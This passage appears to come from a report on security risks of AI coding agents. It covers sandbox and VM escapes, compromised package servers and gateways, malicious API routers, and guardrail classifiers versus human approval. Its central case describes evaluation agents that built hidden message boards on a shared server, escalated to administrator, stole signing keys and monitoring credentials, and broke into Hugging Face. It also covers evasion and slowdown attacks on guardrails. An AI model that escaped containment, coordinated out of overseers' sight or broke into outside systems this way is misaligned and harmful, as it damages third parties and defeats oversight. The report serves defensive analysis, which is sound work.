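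Putting the agent and its helpers in one container is another way to give them the same limits, but this can weaken the agent's own sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that Claude Code's sandbox works in a reduced mode inside containers, and that Cursor's sandbox needs host features that a container may not provide. NVIDIA considers hooks, small programs that can block an agent's action before it happens, the most reliable control that the agents themselves offer inside containers. But hooks add a component, and they protect the developer only if the agent can't change their settings. Pillar found that Cursor ran hooks from a file that the agent could edit.

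#### Records of what the agent wrote

Recording which files came from the agent, and which programs later ran them, adds a component without removing any attack path. It can reveal unanticipated attacks because it doesn't need a list of dangerous files. But Cohen and colleagues note that another program may use a file microseconds after the agent writes it, so the record may only help with cleanup after an attack.

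The record could prevent harm if the editor asked for the developer's approval before running anything the agent had written. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval when an agent creates or changes files that trigger automatic actions. Requiring approval brings back the problem of developers who approve prompts without reading them.

#### Smaller virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't immediately expose the host. But it also adds a large component, the software that imitates a computer's hardware. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August 2026 test at the security company Trail of Bits. A model specialized in security work was told to break out of a conventional virtual machine and, by Dinaburg's count, did so three times. A microVM imitates much less hardware, which removes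 many of the escape paths that a conventional virtual machine opens. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Firecracker, the microVM software that Vercel uses, provided some containment, but that vulnerabilities remained.

Making a virtual machine smaller leaves the host's kernel the same size. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) covers a flaw that let code in a microVM read parts of the host's memory. The researcher Paulos Yibelo found it during Vercel's challenge. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker or Vercel's settings. Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service but said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo also took control of a host, though only on lab machines, and nobody has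 reported a real attack. Most large clouds use the same part of Linux to keep customers apart, so a single flaw there can affect many companies.

An agent in a virtual machine can still get code to run outside it if the developer shares the project folder with the machine, as Docker's usual setup does. The agent writes a file in the folder, and the developer's editor runs it. The developer could keep the folder separate and copy out only finished work, but the copying tool would then have to read files from a hostile source. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's own copying tools, including the one for Docker Sandboxes, that let a malicious sandbox create or replace other files on the developer's computer when the developer copied files out. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reports a flaw, since fixed, in the broker attached to Docker Sandboxes. It allowed an add-on the developer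 had once approved to send the real API keys to an attacker.

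## Incidents in which shared gateways and proxies were attacked

Researchers revealed most of the sandbox flaws above through demonstrations, but two shared components were actually attacked in 2026. One was Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI had placed between its agents and the internet. The other was LiteLLM, a gateway that many organizations place between their software and the companies that run AI models.

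### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must find and exploit a vulnerability in a given program. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, without the safeguards that its products have, so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet, but agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public registries online.

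OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory to limit the agents' direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory supplied it, downloading it first if necessary. In principle, each agent could then reach only that server instead of the whole internet.

Unlike the agents, the Artifactory server had its own internet access so that it could download packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. It also served many agents at once, and OpenAI gave many workloads (separate training and evaluation jobs) the same credential for it. That credential let an agent store files on the server as well as download packages. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, describes it in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) as an upload credential "left behind".

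### A message board and a way out

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. It stored a note on Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but the shared credential let them leave and read notes without exploiting any flaw.

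By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to other websites. The server had become a confused deputy, using its internet access for agents that weren't supposed to have any. One agent's discovery became available to many through the message board. A month later, they exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's and then ran their own commands on the server.

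OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules. | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
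| July 5 | Heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had gained an administrator's powers. | They took the server offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. | They stopped ExploitGym and, the next day, linked the agents to a break-in at another company. |

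The July 5 repair erased the message board, and on July 9 agents tried and failed to become administrators again. But the new server still had internet access, and many agents still shared it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8 (UTC) an agent reached an outside website through Artifactory.

Later that day, agents built a second message board by writing messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and some agents first noticed the others from traces of their package downloads. Withdrawing the shared credential therefore couldn't keep the agents apart.

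Investigators for METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, joined by one from the research group Redwood Research. The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the second board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. These figures are approximate because the investigators had incomplete records and relied on AI agents to read most of them. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

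### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help with their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, then exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and its private network.

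Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. The company had to fix the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

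Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI supplied software packages to its agents, and no way to know that the agents' isolation had already failed in May. An assessment of only the harm to OpenAI would have missed most of the damage, much as a bank that counted only its own fraud losses would have overestimated how much chip cards reduced fraud.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 9, they got Artifactory to store one of their files under a trusted file's name, though OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. On July 13, they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its credentials. On July 19, agents running a different model found that key in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets.

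### Direct internet access, or no packages

OpenAI's experience with another component, WebCache, suggests that letting the agents contact the public registries directly would have been worse for outsiders. WebCache gave some workloads access to internet content under central controls. On May 26, agents using it found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, created a repository with one of them and set up a small proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service. The proxy was working within an hour of the agents' first recorded change to the site. OpenAI describes no flaw in WebCache that the agents needed to exploit, and has found no link between this episode and the July break-in.

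The Artifactory package server made the internet harder for agents to reach, because those that went out through it first had to find unknown vulnerabilities. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, or more than 300 years on one AI chip. But the server also gave the agents a privileged machine inside OpenAI's network to take over, which direct access to public registries wouldn't have done. It is harder to blame Artifactory alone for giving the agents a meeting point, because agents with internet access can leave messages for each other on public websites.

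The opposite choice was to install every package in advance and give the agents no package server. That would have removed both the way out and the message board, but an agent couldn't then have installed a package that nobody expected it to need. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when expected tools or internet access were missing. Cutting off packages could therefore lead to more probing, though there would be less for the agents to find.

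As a middle course, OpenAI could have given each run its own read-only package server, filled beforehand by a separate machine. The agents would then have shared no storage, and a server they took over would have had no internet access to misuse. But OpenAI would have had to run and update many servers and predict which packages each run needed.

After July 20, OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from reaching Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. It required every workload in that environment to run in a microVM and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage.

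Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service. When a task requires internet content, they may use a service that supplies stored copies of it. This service takes over part of Artifactory's role. OpenAI has to make sure that agents can't write to the service, see each other's requests on it or get it to fetch new pages.

### Controls with the same exception

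OpenAI's main security lesson is that each goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat them all at once. The incident supports this, but it also shows how easily controls can fail to be independent. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's separate network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, which those controls allowed it to contact.

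The day before, agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server, although no agent is known to have broken out of the sandbox that day. The sandbox and the network controls both made an exception for this server, so anyone who could misuse it could get past both.

OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The second layer won't add much if both allow the same exceptions.

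OpenAI also warns other organizations to expect attacks on the *control environment*, the systems that enforce and monitor security. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed some internal systems. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The agents also read secrets that day, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI plans to install more sensors, which makes sense given how long the agents went unnoticed, but it will have to protect the credentials for those sensors too.

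JFrog draws a different lesson, that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. It notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs help, but repair speed doesn't explain this incident well. The agents exploited one unknown flaw after another in Artifactory between May and July, and nobody can patch a flaw before learning of it. Taking away the server's internet access would have made several of those flaws much less useful. JFrog sells Artifactory, so it has an interest in a remedy that lets customers keep using it.

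### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one common format. Developers can include it in their program as a library, or an organization can run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests on to the AI companies. The gateway can hold the organization's keys for all of those companies and check each caller's own LiteLLM key, which makes it a kind of credential broker.

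On March 24, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. They searched the computer they ran on for passwords, API keys, cloud credentials and server login keys, then sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on that computer as stolen.

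The attackers got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code before each release. Dholakia and Jaff are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, and they present this as their understanding at the time, with an outside investigation still under way. They identify three contributing causes:

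- Every step of the release process ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
- Those credentials included long-lived ones for publishing new versions.
- The developers hadn't *pinned* Trivy to a version they had checked, so their system accepted a malicious one.

The security company Integrity360 reports that in late February an automated AI bot stole a privileged access token from Trivy's project. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM's release system ran that version, and the group obtained its credential for publishing on PyPI.

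Like Symantec's scan engine, the Trivy scanner had more access than its job required. It needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it didn't need the credential used to publish it. LiteLLM's developers could fix this without giving up the scanner. They began moving scanning and publishing into separate environments, replacing permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones, and pinning the tools they use. However, a pinned scanner doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it.

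It's hard to tell how many people the malicious versions harmed. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital, part of the UK's health service, said in an alert that they were removed from general access almost three hours after they appeared. LiteLLM also told people who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours that they might be affected.

heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* cites an estimate by the security company Snyk of about 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, 40 minutes would mean roughly 94,000 downloads and three hours more than 400,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one automated system may download a package many times and many systems ask for an older version.

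### A flaw in the gateway's key check

The March attack didn't affect the official gateway. LiteLLM distributes it as a Docker image with pinned components, and that image didn't use the poisoned packages. A month later, the gateway turned out to have a serious flaw unrelated to Trivy.

The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks whether a caller has a valid key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the code mixed text from the caller into a database query. This is SQL injection, which programmers have long known how to prevent. An attacker without a valid key could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, which could expose the credentials the gateway managed.

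Dholakia and Jaffer add in *Security Update* that the damage in any one organization would depend on who could reach its gateway, what its database held and what permissions the database gave. Someone had reported the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty program, and the developers released a fixed version before announcing the flaw.

OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a vulnerability record published on April 24, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.8 out of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) shows that on May 8 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to have been exploited, with a repair deadline of May 11. The listing confirms that attackers used the flaw but doesn't include the number of victims.

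In late March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that, based on their investigation so far, "no unauthenticated attacks" could be made against the gateway. LiteLLM also published a list of versions it had verified as safe and released a new version, 1.83.0. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.83.0 and several versions on the list. LiteLLM had checked the listed versions for malicious code and correctly found none, but that check couldn't rule out mistakes by its own programmers.

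Other flaws followed. An October 1 update to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven LiteLLM advisories. One flaw let any authenticated user make the gateway send out the keys it held for AI companies. An agent that calls models through the gateway is normally an authenticated user, so an attacker who controlled the agent by prompt injection might have been able to exploit a flaw like this.

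### How far LiteLLM is a defense

Whether these events count as relocated risk depends on why an organization installed LiteLLM. Suppose a company has fifty agents, each with a copy of the company's keys for three AI providers. It moves those keys to a LiteLLM gateway and gives each agent a LiteLLM key instead. A hijacked agent can no longer reveal the provider keys, and staff can cancel its LiteLLM key without disturbing the other agents. The gateway is a defense for this company, so the database flaw is relocated risk.

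Many people who use LiteLLM aren't trying to protect their keys. A developer may include the library only to avoid writing separate code for each AI company, and the keys stay on the developer's computer. Some people didn't choose LiteLLM at all. The company warned that agent frameworks and other tools could have installed it automatically as a component. For these users, the March attack was an ordinary risk of running other people's software, and it doesn't show that protecting keys with a gateway is dangerous.

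The two events also affected different people. The poisoned releases reached people who installed the Python package, while users of the official gateway image avoided them. The database flaw affected the gateway, including the official image, but not programs that used LiteLLM only as a library. Adding the two events together would overstate the risk of credential brokers.

Trivy, a security scanner, is the clearer example of a defense that added risk. LiteLLM's developers ran it to improve security, and by their account the attackers got the credentials they needed through it. As with antivirus software, nobody has published how much harm the scanner had prevented before then.

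### Routers that were malicious from the start

In the LiteLLM and Artifactory cases, the operators of the shared component were honest. Some people send their agents' requests through a *router* that a stranger runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes routers as forwarding requests to AI companies, managing the keys in one place and spreading the load. Most customers probably don't see a router as a defense, but it occupies the same position as a gateway, so it shows what a dishonest component there can do.

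A router handles traffic in unencrypted form, so it can read everything that passes through it. It can also change the model's reply without the agent detecting it, because AI companies don't sign their replies in a way that would reveal a change. If the model's reply contains one command and the router substitutes another, the agent runs the substitute.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through online marketplaces such as Taobao and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They planted their own credentials in the traffic and watched whether anyone used them.

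| Behavior | Routers |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Used the researchers' Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 1 |

The same router may appear in more than one row, so adding the rows could count it more than once. About 2% of the routers inserted malicious code. The true share may be higher, since a router that attacks only under certain conditions might not attack during a test.

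Routers run by honest operators can become dangerous too. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up weakly protected decoys, which attracted far more traffic and exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval, so a malicious reply could have taken effect at once. A customer who checks a router's operator may still not know whose keys and servers the router uses.

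The researchers tested three defenses that customers could install themselves: a rule-based filter that fails closed, a screen for abnormal replies and a tamper-resistant log. Crosley reports that the screen caught 89.0% of plain attacks but only about half of those designed to evade it. The researchers' preferred remedy, according to Crosley, is for AI companies to sign their replies. A signature would let the agent detect a changed command wherever the change happened, so the customer would no longer have to trust the router to leave commands intact. Signing wouldn't stop a router from reading secrets, and the researchers found no major AI company offering it.

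*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a way to protect secrets as well. Its router, AEGIS, handles unencrypted traffic only inside an *enclave*, a sealed area of a processor that the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The customer can check which program is running in the enclave before sending anything. AEGIS blocked all four attacks its designers tried, with little delay. Customers would have to trust the enclave's program and the processor's maker instead of the router's operator. That is probably a good trade for someone using an anonymous router, though researchers have shown that an operator can sometimes infer what an enclave is processing.

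### What the cases have in common

In all these cases, one component served many clients, so each break-in was more valuable to attackers. One method of misusing Artifactory worked for hundreds of agents. A single credential let attackers publish to everyone who installed LiteLLM, and one gateway database could hold all of an organization's AI keys. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimize shared mechanisms applies to every case.

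The components or their clients also had more access than they needed. Agents that only needed to download packages could also upload files, and Trivy ran beside credentials it didn't need. Removing that access would have disrupted little. Other access was harder to remove, because Artifactory had to download packages from an outside source and a gateway needs a key to call an AI company.

People were slow to recognize some of the attacks, but not all. OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first signs in late May to understand what its agents were doing, even though its monitoring tools had worked and several employees had seen part of the problem. The flaw in LiteLLM's key check remained after a security review. By contrast, PyPI removed the poisoned LiteLLM releases on the day they appeared, but that was too late for anyone who had already installed one, because their credentials were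 stolen within moments.

The cases differ most in who the attacker was. At OpenAI, the attackers were the agents that the package server was supposed to contain. LiteLLM's attackers were outsiders, and in the router cases they were often the operators that customers had chosen. A remedy for one case may therefore not help in another. Separate package servers would have kept OpenAI's agents from sharing storage but wouldn't have protected LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Signed replies would expose a router that changes commands but wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet.

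### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often shared gateways fail: how many organizations run them, for how long, and how many attacks they withstand. Organizations also don't detect or disclose every break-in, so the known cases probably overrepresent large companies and dramatic events.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, of which about 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. These numbers don't show how likely an agent is to attack, because the agents taught one another and so their attempts weren't independent. If the first few had failed to find a way out, the number that joined the attack might have been close to zero.

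OpenAI's tests were also unusual. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype trained to be persistent. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for Codex could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. A rate taken from the July tests would therefore be far too high for ordinary use of a coding agent, but it could be too low for an agent that a skilled attacker was directing.

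In the router study, 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious code, but these were anonymous services from marketplaces and public lists. A company that runs its own gateway can't take that rate as its chance of a break-in, because it has to worry about flaws in the software and theft of its credentials, which the study didn't measure.

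## Guardrail models and human approval in experiments and usage data

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for one defense, the check on a coding agent's proposed actions. At first, a person made this check for both companies' agents. Many users approved nearly everything or turned the approval prompts off, so both companies now offer a guardrail model that decides instead. In Anthropic's main test, the model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But many agents share this service, so an error, a delay or an outage can affect all of them at once.

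### What the guardrail reads and which actions wait

A guardrail model sits between an agent and its tools. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design. The agent proposes an action, such as a shell command. The guardrail receives the proposal, the user's task, the material the agent has read and its earlier actions, then writes an analysis that ends in a verdict to allow or block the action. The action waits for the verdict because a harmful command may be impossible to undo once it has run.

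Coding products save time by sending only some actions to a guardrail model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which a model called the classifier replaces the user as approver. Claude Code first applies fixed rules, then approves reading and most edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. The classifier reviews everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, before it runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature of Codex, in which a second agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

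These shortcuts could leave some risky actions unchecked, such as edits to the kind of project files that Pillar Security exploited. Claude Code therefore sends changes to certain files, including Git and code editor settings, to the classifier, but its list of these files may be incomplete.

The two products also give their reviewers different material. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read tool output, where hostile text usually arrives, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding the tool output and explanations made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

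Because the classifier doesn't see tool output, it can't verify some facts. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, for example, the classifier can't check whether that number came from a real list or the agent made it up. Codex's reviewer sees relevant tool output and can look things up, so it can judge some actions better. However, text that an attacker plants on a web page can also reach it more directly.

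### What people do with approval prompts

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most edits and commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users do read some requests closely, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

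Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

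Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because testers missed more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own systems, since mistakes in the practice environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for either concern to explain easily.

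Many people also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program.

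OpenAI saw the same behavior among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that approval prompts had led a sizable minority to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program it writes without a person's approval.

### How well a model does the same job

Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review, an automatic reviewer, than with manual approval. In their example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

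Reducing interruptions is useful only if the reviewer still catches dangerous actions. Claude Code's classifier uses two steps to balance these aims. The first is a fast check that gives a one-word answer and is biased toward blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Fast check alone | Both steps |
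|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 of only 52 actions. If those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

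In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, a request that didn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. Researchers ran Claude Code in 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do, with jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode allowed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the risky actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of those that did. This is a second-hand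 account, and an AI model did much of the labeling. It doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's figures, because vague requests are the cases in which Anthropic says its classifier struggles.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for injections fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included those that deleted or altered data, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

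A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a better idea of what such a reviewer adds to an agent's own resistance. Prompt injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so Anthropic's classifier had almost nothing to stop. The comparison between the companies is less reliable because OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools.

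Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

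The evidence supports replacing human review with automatic review for most people, who approve nearly everything. It doesn't show that automatic review is better than careful human review. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### More freedom because the check exists

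Once a model handles approvals, people give agents more to do. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave an agent running for hours, and says that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The delivery-robot company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, so nobody is watching overnight to catch a mistake that the classifier missed.

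Anthropic has also loosened its advice about other defenses. When it released auto mode as a preview, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. The current documentation says auto mode needs no isolation and describes a sandbox as an additional layer. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A user who follows the newer advice and works without a sandbox depends much more on the classifier than one who followed the original advice.

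The experiment with testers gives a rough idea of how much extra freedom for the agent would cancel out the benefit of auto mode. People missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%. After a typical user switched to auto mode, the agent could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human approval. For a careful reviewer who misses only 5%, auto mode would more than double the number that got through, even if the agent did no extra work.

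Auto mode helps most for people who had turned off permission prompts out of approval fatigue, because their agents had been acting without any check. It also ignores rules that allow almost any program to run, so the classifier checks those commands too.

### Who deals with false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day that need a guardrail's approval. A guardrail with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop 100 of them, and a person who spent two minutes reviewing each would need more than three hours a day. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, the guardrail would stop 40, and reviewing them would take about 80 minutes.

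Both companies reduce this workload by first telling the agent that the reviewer has refused the action, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. At OpenAI, it finds an acceptable one after more than half of denials. If that also held for false alarms, fewer than 50 of the 100 would reach a person. Claude Code turns to the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

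Administrators also take on some of the work. Anthropic says the classifier initially trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories linked to it, so it blocks routine actions, such as sending code to an organization's other repositories, until someone lists those repositories as trusted. Each entry prevents future false alarms, but a careless one also gives a hijacked agent another approved place to send data.

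If dangerous actions are rare, most alarms will be false even when the guardrail is accurate. Suppose the agents in the example also attempt 10 dangerous actions a day and the guardrail catches 8. Staff then see 108 alarms, of which 100 are false. People who learn that alarms are usually false have a reason to override them without looking, which brings back the fatigue that the guardrail was supposed to prevent. They may also switch the guardrail off, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can deliberately cause false alarms in guard models that check images and text.

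A count of blocked actions doesn't show how many were blocked correctly. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If a session has 25 harmless actions that need approval, each with a 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% (1 − 0.996²⁵).

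Other guardrail models raise false alarms much more often on difficult material. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that screen chat messages. It used PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guardrail model | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.0% |
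| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% |

These rates far overestimate false alarms on ordinary traffic, because every request in the set was chosen to provoke one. A low rate also doesn't make a model good, since ShieldGemma 27B had the fewest false alarms but was among the worst at identifying harmful text. Guardrail models may also raise false alarms on agents that work on security, because these agents' harmless commands often look like attacks.

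In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations mostly measure how well guardrails stop attacks and often overlook false alarms and overhead. They recommend also measuring how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests, how much delay it adds and how much memory it needs.

### When the guardrail is slow

A guardrail that reasons before it answers takes longer on some inputs than on others, which an attacker can exploit. When Zhou and colleagues put text in material that agents would read, the guardrail generated 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual across eight underlying models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

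They also tested four kinds of agent in working systems. The worst cases are much higher than the averages.

| Agent | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent | 27.6 times the delay per step | 131 times the delay |
| Group of cooperating agents | 1.6 to 10.3 times the delay, depending on where the text was | 148 times the delay |
| Coding agent | 5.5 to 25.9 times the tokens, depending on where the text was | 36 times the tokens |
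| Desktop agent | 14.4 times the delay | Not given separately |

The longest check took more than 12 minutes. For the coding agent, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the time spent on checks in a typical task could rise from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. Hostile text can also stay in a project's files and slow down every agent that later works on them.

The delay can spread to agents that never read the hostile text. In one test, four otherwise independent agents shared a guardrail that handled one request at a time. When one agent's check took very long, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the group completed its work 23.3% more slowly.

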